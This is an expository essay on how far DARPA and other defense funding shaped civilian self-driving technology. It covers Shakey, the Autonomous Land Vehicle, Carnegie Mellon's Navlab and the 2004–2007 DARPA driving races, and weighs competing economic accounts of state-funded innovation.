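# How much defense research funding has shaped civilian autonomy technology

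## What it would mean for defense funding to have shaped autonomy

Civilian autonomy technology consists of machines used outside the military that sense, decide and move without continuous human control, such as robotaxis, consumer drones and household robots. Carmakers, technology companies, universities, civilian ministries and defense ministries have all funded it. The best-known defense funder in the United States is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research and held races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Scholars disagree about how much defense money matters to civilian technology.

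The popular view is that the military created the self-driving car. Live Science's *DARPA and Drone Cars* has the subtitle "How the US Military Spawned Self-Driving Car Revolution". In Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*, DARPA program manager Stuart Young says the Stanford University car that won in 2005 "spawned the self-driving community and the autonomous vehicle industry". Carnegie Mellon University took part in all three DARPA races, and according to its Robotics Institute's *Autonomous "Self-Driving" Vehicles*, hardware and software its people have built since the 1980s are in the "DNA" of every modern self-driving car. DARPA and Carnegie Mellon both have an interest in this story.

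The evidence for the claim is mostly a sequence of events. After the races, Google hired many of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon participants, and several of them later founded their own companies. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this sequence in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2019* but concedes that there is "no evidence of their causal effect". Patent filings on autonomous vehicles did begin to climb in the mid-2000s, but computers were also getting faster in those years, and the internet and smartphones were spreading. The companies with the most patents were Ford, Toyota and Bosch, while Google and its subsidiary Waymo ranked eighth.

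Testing the claim properly would require knowing what would have happened without the defense money, including the DARPA races of the 2000s, and nobody can observe that. Comparing teams that got money with teams that did not is only a partial substitute, because funders choose whom to fund. *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?* (Karlson, Sandström and Wennberg, 2021) describes this problem for subsidies to companies, where recipients differ from other firms before they receive any money and many draw on several kinds of support at once. Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles for two decades before it raced one, partly with earlier DARPA money, so its work before the races is not an unfunded baseline. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) acknowledged that the race's effects are not "easy to quantify".

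### Who pays for defense research

The Defense Department accounted for half of all federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Its budget for research, development, testing and evaluation was $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Most of that goes to the Air Force, Army, Navy and Space Force. DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and other bodies share a "Defense-wide" account of $35.2 billion.

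Officials sort the spending by type of work, using codes 6.1 to 6.8. For a driverless supply truck, basic research (6.1) might pay for the mathematics of estimating position from noisy sensors, applied research (6.2) for a method of spotting ditches, advanced technology development (6.3) for a test vehicle in the desert, and advanced components and prototypes (6.4) for a prototype close to what soldiers would use. The later codes cover engineering for production (6.5), management (6.6), upgrades to systems already approved or in service (6.7) and software pilots (6.8). Upgrades alone took $51.8 billion in 2025, while codes 6.1 to 6.3 together, which the department calls its science and technology budget, took $18.9 billion, or 13 percent. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the money that could plausibly have started a new civilian technology.

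DARPA is a small agency, with little more than a hundred people and $3 billion, according to Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. It has no research facilities, and its program managers, often scientists on loan from universities and industry, place the work with outside teams. The military services also have research offices, including the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office, and the Defense Department runs grant programs and fellowships for university scientists. The 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reported that universities spend nearly half of the defense basic research budget. Some universities depend heavily on this money. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) puts the Defense Department's share of Carnegie Mellon's research funding at 42 percent.

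The terms of DARPA's funding have also changed over time, and so has the research it paid for. The Eisenhower administration founded the agency in 1958, as ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In the early 1960s, as Fuchs recounts, its director valued scientific merit above immediate military use. The Vietnam War pushed the agency toward military purposes, and a director who arrived in 1975 wanted milestones and "mid-term exams" from every project. By the 1980s, the concern was industrial competition.

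### What "shaped" could mean

Suppose a technology arrived in year T with design D, and without defense money would have arrived in year T′ with design D′. The money *created* the technology if it would never have arrived otherwise. It *accelerated* the technology by T′ − T years if T′ is later than T. It *steered* the technology if D′ differs from D, whether or not the date changed. If the dates and designs are both about the same, the money made no lasting difference. The money could also have delayed the technology, if military projects drew scarce engineers away from civilian ones.

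A hypothetical walking robot illustrates creation. It needs a joint motor that costs $2 million apiece, and no company will develop the motor because no customer would pay that price. An army funds the work for fifteen years, the cost falls to a few thousand dollars, and household robots follow. To support this account, a historian would look for other people who tried to build the motor with other money. The case for creation is good if nobody tried or everyone who tried gave up for lack of funds, but one independent civilian success anywhere in the world would refute it.

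Defense funding could instead have accelerated autonomy. For example, a robotaxi service might open in 2020, when carmakers and investors on their own would have taken until 2028. If funding had this effect, there should be civilian groups following much the same path a few years behind. Progress should also speed up when defense money arrives and slow down when it stops.

Suppose that carmakers, left alone, would have buried magnets in the highways and put cheap receivers in the cars. An army cannot count on finding magnets in a foreign desert, so it pays for vehicles that carry all their own sensors, including lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Civilian engineers then adopt the same approach. The cars might reach the public in the same year either way, so dates would not reveal this kind of influence. Detecting it would require documents tracing a design choice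 to a military requirement, and evidence that a different choice was made where the funder was civilian.

Defense funding can also have no lasting effect. For example, a defense agency might pay a university team in 2006 to write mapping software that a carmaker was about to hire the same people to write in 2007. One sign of this would be crowding out, in which private research spending falls as public spending rises. (In the opposite, crowding in, public spending causes private spending to rise.) Another would be a commercial product from which engineers had long since removed every funded part.

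The commonest piece of evidence in popular histories, that a team with defense money got there first, is compatible with all of these stories.

### How the money reaches a technology

The simplest channel is the research contract, in which an agency specifies the work and pays for it. The economist Vernon Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, gives the example of ARPA's contract with the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman for the machines that would route messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The firm had a system design nine months later. An agency can instead offer an inducement prize, stating a goal and a reward in advance and leaving the method to the contestants. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a 142-mile desert drive but awarded nothing, since the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles.

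Defense funding also pays to train people. The economist Mariana Mazzucato describes in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011) how DARPA helped universities set up computer science departments in the 1960s. The effect of such a grant may appear thirty years later in a company that has never held a defense contract, so it is potentially large and very hard to trace.

Defense money can also shape a technology through purchases of early products. By Ruttan's figures, defense buyers still accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960. Their orders lowered unit costs by adding to producers' accumulated output, an effect known as the learning curve. If each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by 20 percent, ten doublings reduce it to about a ninth. Historical arguments for military influence often don't distinguish these purchases from research funding, but strong evidence for the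 influence of procurement may be only weak evidence for the influence of research grants.

An agency also affects a field by choosing which problems to fund and by setting rules for testing, safety or publication. DARPA required vehicles in its 2007 race to obey California traffic law. Recipients can set rules too. Carnegie Mellon's default policy is that its academic departments accept defense money only if researchers remain free to publish.

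Most people think of defense funding's influence as spin-off, the movement of technology from military to civilian use. The classic case is the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. The reverse, spin-on, has become more common, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Defense Department relies increasingly on technology from commercial markets. Sometimes the direction is hard to identify. Boeing could afford to develop its 707 airliner because it had won an Air Force tanker contract, but it developed the 747 from a military transport design that had lost to Lockheed's.

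### Competing accounts of the money's effect

Mazzucato argues that the state is the main driver of radically new technology. Such technology needs money ten or twenty years before it can earn any, she says, while companies generally invest in products three to five years away. In computing, aviation, nuclear power, the internet and biotechnology, she argues, the American state paid during the uncertain years. Public officials also did more than provide money. DARPA's staff introduced researchers to entrepreneurs and young firms to investors, and helped bring products to market. She concludes that the state created these revolutions, in the sense that none would have occurred without it in the lead.

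Ruttan makes a similar argument about the military in particular. He argues that private firms have weak incentives to fund a radically new technology because they cannot capture gains that spread across the whole economy. Such technologies usually need decades of support, which military research and purchasing supplied in six cases (aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space). But in his abstract, Ruttan concludes that these industries would have been "substantially delayed" without this support. That means defense funding accelerated them, which is a weaker claim than Mazzucato's. He also expected the defense contribution to shrink, partly because the agencies had turned to short-term missions after the Cold War. In a *Review article* on Ruttan's book, the reviewer found the research too casual to support its conclusions.

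Fuchs, in a study first published in 2010, emphasizes how DARPA organizes research rather than how much it spends. She conducted more than fifty interviews about one DARPA office and its work on semiconductor materials between 1992 and 2008. She argues that the people who could open a new direction in research often do not know one another, especially since the decline of large corporate laboratories. Conferences and firms only partly fill this gap, because conferences depend on an existing community and firms pursue their own profits. A DARPA program manager talks to everyone in the field and knows who is working on what. The manager can bring scattered scientists together, give seed money to the themes they share, require them to attend workshops, and thereby signal to other funders that the direction is sound. On this account, a small agency can change where a field goes without either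 picking a winning company or leaving matters to the market. If Fuchs is right, the size of a grant is a poor guide to its effect. Her interviews are good evidence of how managers operate, but they cannot show whether the same researchers would have found one another anyway.

The opposing camp holds that civilian demand and private capital are mostly responsible for new technology, and that writers like Mazzucato overstate the state's role. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, Mingardi (2015) notes that government spending grew from about a tenth of national income to more than 40 percent in nearly all Western democracies during the twentieth century. On this argument, when governments spend that much, almost any invention will have some public money in its history, so finding it proves little. In a short piece for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), Deirdre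 McCloskey and Mingardi also object to treating every link in a chain of events as irreplaceable; by that reasoning, the city that built the road outside Google's office caused the search engine. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), they trace modern wealth to human ingenuity set free by a change in ideas, not to state direction.

Two further premises concern what happens after an invention leaves the laboratory. The first, from Karlson and colleagues, is that an invention becomes a valuable innovation when entrepreneurs discover what customers will pay for, as they did with the iPhone. The second is that officials lack both the information and the incentives to make that discovery themselves. Evaluations of public support for companies, including a review of 77 studies, show mixed results, but they deal largely with subsidies, tax credits and business advice, which work differently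 from a DARPA contract.

Mingardi adds that the commercial internet was an unintended by-product of defense spending, so nobody can credit the government with aiming for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants the state to plan the next industry, but it matters much less to the question of causation, because defense spending can have effects that nobody intended. His stronger argument comes from the historian Price Fishback, whom he quotes as judging the military's role in the internet's early technologies sufficient but "arguably" not necessary.

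A last account is more about how defense money steered research than whether it sped research up. Widder and colleagues argue that academic researchers need grants, that defense agencies write the calls for proposals, and that even calls for "basic" research ask for relevance to national security. Applicants therefore learn to frame their problems as the military would. Agencies also borrow ideas from researchers, but Widder and colleagues argue that this mutual influence ties a field's agenda to military ends over time. Historians have made related arguments about Cold War physics. The military supplied 98 percent of the field's academic research funds in 1954, according to figures from Paul Forman that Kaiser (2020) reproduces in *Cold War Classroom*. Funding calls show what agencies hoped for, but not what researchers did with the money.

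Fuchs and Widder's group both describe steering, and they differ mainly over whether to admire it. Mazzucato and her critics have a sharper factual dispute, over what would have taken the state's place if it had stayed out. None of them uses the self-driving car as the main test, so each account applies to autonomy by analogy.

### Timeline

- **1962:** ARPA sets up its Information Processing Techniques Office, an early funder of computing and artificial intelligence.
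- **1966:** The Stanford Research Institute begins work, with ARPA money, on Shakey, a mobile robot that plans its own movements.
- **1970:** The Mansfield Amendment restricts military funding to research with a clear link to a military function.
- **1986:** Carnegie Mellon starts driving Navlab 1, a computer-controlled van, with DARPA support.
- **1987:** European carmakers and universities begin PROMETHEUS, a civilian program on automated driving.
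- **2004–2005:** No vehicle finishes DARPA's first desert race; five complete the second.
- **2007:** Six vehicles complete DARPA's Urban Challenge, among simulated city traffic.
- **2009:** Google starts the self-driving project that later becomes Waymo.
- **2025:** Twenty years after the second race, R&D World reports autonomous vehicles on city streets from Austin and San Francisco to Shanghai.
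- **2026:** The Congressional Research Service describes a Defense Department that increasingly depends on commercial technology.

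## What the records of military robot vehicle programs show

By the time DARPA held its first race in 2004, the US military had been funding robot vehicles for nearly forty years. The contracts, technical papers and histories from that period are the most direct evidence of what that funding produced.

### Shakey

Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) proposed an intelligent mobile robot in 1964, and ARPA began supporting the project in 1966, according to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*. The official purpose was to create "intelligent automata" for military "reconnaissance", according to History of Information's *Stanford Research Institute Develops Shakey, the First Intelligent Mobile Robot*. In practice, the robot, called Shakey, drove around a few rooms containing blocks and ramps. An operator could tell it to push a block off a platform, and a large remote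 computer would use the robot's cameras and touch sensors to work out a route and a sequence of moves.

The Shakey project ended in 1972 without producing anything an army could use. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* calls the robot "not a practical tool" but credits it with advances in visual analysis and route finding. Much of the detail of the work was still hard for other researchers to get when Nilsson (1984) reprinted parts of the project's technical reports in *Shakey the Robot*.

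The strongest claim for Shakey's later influence concerns its layered software, which had physical actions at the bottom, planning in the middle, and execution and error recovery at the top. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* reports that many later robots adopted this design, including Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's 2005 race. That would connect a 1966 defense grant to a driverless car, but engineers can arrive at a layered design independently, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence.

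### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's next big attempt was part of a much larger program, *Strategic Computing* (1983), which aimed to turn recent progress in artificial intelligence and microelectronics into "machine intelligence technology" for defense. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) reports that Army engineers expected the program to cost $600 million from 1984 to 1988. It eventually became a ten-year, billion-dollar effort, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

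The program included a driverless vehicle partly for political reasons. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general research and let applications follow. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought he could not win support for that in Washington, so he built the pitch around three military applications. The Air Force would get an assistant for pilots, the Navy software for managing battles, and the Army the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV).

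The program chose a land vehicle partly by chance. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, records that Kahn first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had classified work in that area. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, then wanted a walking machine. Colleagues persuaded him that legs would multiply the engineering problems for little gain, so he settled for wheels.

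In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month contract for $10.6 million, with an option for another $6 million. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with racks of computers and an air conditioner inside.

### How it found the road

Martin Marietta's engineers explain the method in Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*. A color camera took a picture of the road ahead, and the software reduced each pixel's red value R and blue value B to a single number:

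F = 0.5R − 0.5B

At the test site near Denver, the pavement was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so the engineers told them apart with a method they called "Red minus Blue". It gave each pixel a score, F = (R − B)/2, which was low for road. For example, a pavement pixel with R = 90 and B = 110 scores −10, while a dirt pixel with R = 150 and B = 90 scores 30. The software used the previous picture to predict where the road would be, sampled pixels there to set a threshold, and classed everything below the threshold as road.

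Next, the software traced the boundary of the road region and picked up to ten points along each edge. It converted these image points into positions on the ground, usually by assuming that the ground was flat. On flat ground, a point that appears at an angle θ below the horizontal is h / tan θ away from a camera at height h. With a camera three meters up, a point 4 degrees below the horizontal is 43 meters away and a point 3 degrees below is 57 meters away, so a one-degree tilt moves the apparent road edge by 14 meters. The ALV's body rocked on its undercarriage whenever it went up or down a hill.

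Other programs joined the edge points into a path and steered along it, using navigation instruments to track the vehicle's position. The vision cycle took just over two seconds. At top speed, the vehicle could travel up to 18 meters between pictures.

The ALV also carried an early lidar, a laser scanner that the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan had developed with DARPA money. Martin Marietta's engineers found that it could locate the road's edges as well as obstacles. But Leighty and Lane reported that at 10 km/h the main image processor could not analyze laser and video data at the same time, so the software had to select one.

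### Goals and results

The contractor and the Army engineers each published a schedule of demonstrations in 1985. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) gives goals up to 1987. Leighty and Lane give goals up to 1990, and some of their distances differ from those in the first schedule. The table compares both schedules with the results that Turk and colleagues, Leighty and Lane, and Roland and Shiman report.

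| Date | Goal as of 1985 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, using vision at least 75% of the way | 1,016 m at an average of about 3.5 km/h, using vision 86% of the way |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h, using vision all the way | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| 1986 | 5 or 20 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h in June; obstacle avoidance, and 20 km/h on clear road, in October |
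| 1987 | 5 or 10 km across open country at 5 km/h | First cross-country drive on a self-planned route in summer; average of 14 km/h on a road in November |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | None; DARPA canceled the program in April |
| 1990 | 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h, and 20 km of woodland | None |

DARPA claimed that the ALV drove a hundred times faster in its first public run than any autonomous vehicle had before, which would put the previous record at about 35 meters an hour. Its top speed then rose to 20 km/h within eighteen months. The vehicle made this progress on a test road that its engineers knew very well. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration.

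### Why it fell short

Vision was much harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin Marietta had expected. Turk and colleagues list dirt on the road, low sun, shadows and patches of fresh tarmac as difficult conditions. According to Roland and Shiman, the system's performance changed from month to month and even from one test to the next. Different roads also needed different software. Maryland's first method for locating the road in three dimensions worked in the laboratory but sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed flat ground and failed on hills. A third method could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

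Computing power was a big part of the problem. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, but computers in 1983 could run only 30 to 40 million. Computers had to become at least 250 times faster, and perhaps more than 3,000 times. DARPA was counting on new parallel computers from another part of Strategic Computing.

Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on management. Kelly had asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, found their answers too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent". After they objected, he settled on a schedule they still thought was too hard. DARPA then added more demonstrations. A public failure might have lost the program its support in Congress, so Martin Marietta's engineers bought proven equipment and wrote software for the next demonstration rather than for driving in general.

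The schedule also kept DARPA from incorporating new research into the vehicle as planned. DARPA signed the vision research contracts after the vehicle contract, some as late as 1986. University researchers were supposed to test their software on the ALV, but it was usually in use for rehearsals. It was also near Denver, far from most of the researchers, and its computers did not initially run Unix, the operating system that academics used.

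In November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best demonstration, a review panel visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the program was "too much demo-driven". Carnegie Mellon was running a rival vehicle, but DARPA agreed with the panel and ended development. For a few months, Martin Marietta offered the ALV as a shared test vehicle. Few researchers came, and those who did mostly wanted sensor images to take home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available would have cost another $3 million to $4 million a year.

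The Army did not save the ALV program. In 1985 Leighty and Lane, who worked for two Army technical organizations, wrote that Army interest in such vehicles was growing. But Roland and Shiman found that the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and had shown little interest in the program. Both accounts may be accurate, since engineers in an army's laboratories can want a technology long before its commanders will pay for it. One officer objected that the ALV would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

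### Navlab

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle survived. Ronald Ohlander, the DARPA manager responsible for vision research, had suspected from the start that Martin Marietta would have no time for experiments. He wanted to see "what a university could do with a lot less money", and hired Carnegie Mellon to work on road following. Its researchers tested Terregator, one of two small robots the university already had from earlier projects, in a Pittsburgh park. The vision system sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and the team had to mark the path's edges with masking tape.

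In May 1985 the group proposed building larger vehicles from Chevrolet vans, at less than $1.2 million for the first two. Budget cuts left it with one, Navlab, which first ran in 1986 with computers, sensors and graduate students all on board. Its top speed was twenty miles per hour, and early tests ran at ten centimeters per second. Nobody had invited the press, so the researchers could try risky ideas and fail.

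Navlab outlasted both Strategic Computing's land vehicle and its own first van. In the early 1990s the group built Navlab II on an Army truck chassis, and it reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. Some of its software used neural networks, including the steering network ALVINN, although Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. By 1995 there were five Navlabs. *PANS* (Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues, 1995) described a portable version that would fit any passenger car and had steered itself for more than 6,000 miles in six months.

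The group's funding became more mixed as it moved toward ordinary roads:

- **Road following and the first van:** DARPA paid, through Strategic Computing. The Army Engineer Topographic Laboratories managed the road-following contract, as they did Martin Marietta's.
- **Navlab II:** DARPA paid again, through a later program for unmanned ground vehicles.
- **Navlab III:** The car was a faculty member's own Honda Accord, with a commercial notebook computer in control.
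- **Automated highways:** In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation supported some of the work through the National Automated Highway System Consortium, which included Carnegie Mellon.

By contrast, Turk and colleagues thank only DARPA and the Army laboratories for supporting the ALV. The research topics at Carnegie Mellon changed along with the funders. Charles Thorpe, who led the Navlab group, lists his publications and students in a curriculum vitae that became a legal exhibit (Thorpe, in *Exhibit 1004*). His papers from the late 1980s and early 1990s are mostly about road following and navigation. Later work includes a 1997 paper on simulating automated highways, a student's 1999 thesis on warning drivers who drift out of their lane, and a 2002 paper on side-collision warnings for city buses. The list does not match papers to sponsors, but an army is unlikely to have sponsored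 research on city buses. Military themes also continued, including in a 2001 thesis on driving vehicles by remote control.

### The Army's demonstrations and DARPA's off-road programs

Military interest revived soon after the ALV's cancellation. Congress put all military robotics into one Defense Department office in 1990, and the 1991 Gulf War publicized smart weapons and unmanned aircraft. Erik Mettala, a DARPA manager, then started Demo I, for remotely driven vehicles, and in 1992 Demo II, for autonomous ones. DARPA had learned from the ALV that a military service had to want the result, so this time the Army shared the cost and the management. Demo II had an explicitly military goal, but it also helped fund Navlab II, which drove on public highways.

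Demo III followed in the late 1990s and sent smaller robots across rough country on scouting exercises. In the early 2000s, DARPA's PerceptOR (Perception for Off-Road Robotics) program tested whether robots could cross terrain that their developers had not seen. A successor program paid Carnegie Mellon to build Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle of several tons that appeared in 2006. The Learning Applied to Ground Robots program, which began around the time of the first DARPA race, gave each research team the same small robot and compared how well their software learned to recognize passable ground. The Army did not adopt any of these machines as a standard vehicle.

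These later programs dealt mostly with rocks, ditches and vegetation. A commercial robotaxi has little use for software that tells tall grass from a boulder, but it also needs to model its surroundings from laser and camera data and plan a path through them. The programs' methods therefore overlap with civilian driving more than their finished systems do.

### Failure or long-term support?

The programs can be read as failures. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) presents Strategic Computing as a warning about ambitious military projects. The funding did not produce a driverless combat vehicle for the Army, and the ALV project never attempted the harder half of its schedule. According to Roland and Shiman, very little of the program's vision research ended up in a working system. Even Carnegie Mellon, whose job was to combine the other groups' software, gave up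 and wrote its own.

Whether a program fielded a vehicle is a poor test of its research funding, though. Leighty and Lane wrote in 1985 that the ALV project was meant to develop navigation technology that many machines could use, and "not vehicle development per se". Roland and Shiman's criticism is more damaging. They argue that the ALV "stifled" new technology and used up money that would have done more good in research. If they are right, some defense money slowed autonomy down. The ALV was expensive and famous, but it contributed less than a van that DARPA's computing office had funded almost as a backup.

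The opposite reading is that the programs succeeded because they kept university laboratories going for twenty years, when few companies wanted driverless vehicles. There is good evidence that one laboratory did keep going. Thorpe lists seventeen doctoral students of his own with theses dated between 1990 and 2004. The Robotics Institute, which he directed from 2000 to 2004, had about 100 doctoral students and $40 million a year in sponsored research. In December 2002 John Nagle, an outside programmer preparing a team for the first DARPA race, reviewed research on computer vision for driving in *Vision for automatic driving* (Nagle 2002). He concluded that "most of the useful literature is from CMU" and added that the university had been struggling with the problem since the late 1980s.

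It is harder to show that defense money kept the laboratory going. DARPA was clearly the main funder of Navlab's first years, and it paid again for Navlab II after the ALV was canceled. But the Department of Transportation later contributed too, and Thorpe's $40 million covers all sponsors. Support was also less steady than "twenty years" suggests, since a budget crisis eliminated four of the five vans Carnegie Mellon had hoped to build. Commercial interest was low mainly in the United States; European carmakers had joined the PROMETHEUS program by 1987.

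On balance, the long-term-support reading fits the record better, at least for Carnegie Mellon between 1984 and the early 1990s. Extending it to every program or the whole period would be a mistake.

Neither reading settles how much later civilian autonomy would have arrived without the money. Progress in computers may have determined the timing. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that Strategic Computing may have come too early and run into bottlenecks that no amount of funding could remove. In that case, DARPA's money in the 1980s could have trained people and produced methods early without bringing a usable car much closer. Dickmanns (2002), who built driverless vehicles in Germany, writes that research there began "completely independently" of DARPA's program at about the same time.

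Program records also contain a lot of information about contract winners and very little about anyone else. About fifteen companies answered DARPA's call for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), and Martin Marietta won the contract over the other two finalists, FMC and General Dynamics. If either of them had gone on to build a driverless vehicle with its own money, that would be better evidence of what would have happened without defense funding than anything in Martin Marietta's reports.

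## The DARPA driving races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) reproduces the clause in a report to Congress on its prizes, and it is looser than most retellings. The wording is "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle would have counted even if a soldier was steering it from a distance. FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) described the clause as an "order" to make a third of the military's ground vehicles autonomous.

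Congress had also authorized DARPA to award cash prizes, and the agency's director, Tony Tether, used that power to hold a race. Ron Kurjanowicz, who managed the 2005 race for DARPA, recalls in his foreword to *The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge* (Buehler, Iagnemma and Singh, 2007) that many experts thought driverless vehicles could not soon cover long distances at speeds useful to an army, and that DARPA expected only a few entries. The agency mainly hoped to take soldiers out of supply convoys. About half of the American soldiers killed in Iraq up to mid-2007 had died in attacks on vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007).

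Despite the races, the armed forces came nowhere near Congress's 2015 goal for a driverless fleet. Timothy Grayson, a DARPA office director who helped judge the first race, gives some reasons in *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society. Even a perfect driverless truck would have to work with several military command systems, each built differently, and soldiers in the convoy would need training to work alongside it.

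### The three contests

The two desert races had similar rules. A vehicle had to drive itself over the whole course in under ten hours, without remote control, and the fastest would win the entire prize. Two or three hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of GPS points, with a speed limit and a permitted width at each. DARPA staff in a truck followed each robot and could stop it by radio. Entrants kept the rights to their inventions, according to the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007), while DARPA kept a nonexclusive license, so teams were free to take their work to a company afterwards.

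| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert, Barstow to Primm | 132 miles of desert around Primm | 60 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Purse | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Result | Nobody finished; best distance 7.4 miles | Five finished, four within the limit | Six finished |

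Sources differ slightly on the number of applicants. For 2004, Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, gives 104, while DARPA's report to Congress gives 106. For 2005, Kurjanowicz counts 197, while the same DARPA report gives 195. For 2007, Shuldiner (2006), in *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge*, reports 11 teams with DARPA funding and 78 others, which matches Kay's total of 89. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reports that two of the 15 finalists in 2004 withdrew at the last minute, so only 13 vehicles set off.

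### From seven miles to 132

Most of the improvement between the first two races was real, but distance alone overstates it. In 2004 the road became narrow and steep at the fifth mile, as AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics* reports, and the four leading vehicles all failed soon after. The hardest stretch in 2005, a winding mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side, came at the end. DARPA also supplied a more detailed route file, with 2,586 points in 2004 and 2,935 for a shorter course in 2005, which cut the average gap between points from about 88 meters to 72. Buehler and colleagues write that clear paths and dense, precise GPS data made the 2005 race "manageable". Still, all but one of the 23 finalists in 2005 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004, and Princeton's car, which drove about nine miles on race day, later drove long stretches of both courses.

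Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, led the 2004 race. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004), in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, explain that the team relied heavily on maps and collected about 650 gigabytes of data covering 50,000 square miles. Once DARPA released the route, a program drew a path along it, and 14 people corrected the path section by section before the start. Sandstorm then followed the path, using lasers to make small adjustments.

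Sandstorm's weak point was adjusting its planned path around obstacles. Its software worked from one laser scan at a time instead of building a map, and it put each detour where the latest scan crossed the path. This works for a bank of earth along the roadside, but the detour comes too late for an isolated post. Sandstorm detected three fence posts and hit all of them. It then struck a boulder, because the team's path ran about a meter left of the road's center and the software allowed almost no deviation from it. At a hairpin bend, the path turned so sharply that a filter discarded the laser data. Sandstorm followed GPS alone, cut the corner, and got stuck on a rock with its front tires burning.

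Some of its rivals failed for simpler reasons. The Golem Group's pickup stalled on a hill after 5.2 miles because its builders had limited the accelerator to half throttle. The brakes on Virginia Tech's vehicle locked at the start.

Stanford's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race in 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA had told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that the team therefore treated the race as a software problem. They started with a Volkswagen Touareg and put five commercial laser scanners on its roof.

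The software divided the ground ahead into a grid. In the simplest version, it marked a cell as containing an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than 15 centimeters. But the scanners were mounted on a car bouncing over ruts, and if the estimate of the car's tilt was wrong by half a degree, ground 22 meters away appeared about 19 centimeters too high or too low (22 m × tan 0.5°), so a flat road seemed to have a step in it. This rule misclassified 12.6 percent of the drivable ground in the test data as obstacles.

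The team found that these errors grew with the time between two measurements, because the tilt estimate drifted. They modeled the error in the height difference between points Z₁ and Z₂, measured at times t₁ and t₂, with a variance that rises in proportion to the gap:

Var(Z₁ − Z₂) = c |t₁ − t₂|

Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 race, detected obstacles by comparing laser readings taken at different times. Drift in the car's estimate of its own position introduced errors into these comparisons. The typical error grew with the square root of the time between readings, so a gap four times as long doubled it. The improved software allowed for this drift before marking an obstacle. To set the software's parameters, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labeled the strip under the wheels as drivable and the strips to either side as obstacles. False alarms fell from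 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of roadside marked as obstacles barely changed, so the software had not simply become less sensitive.

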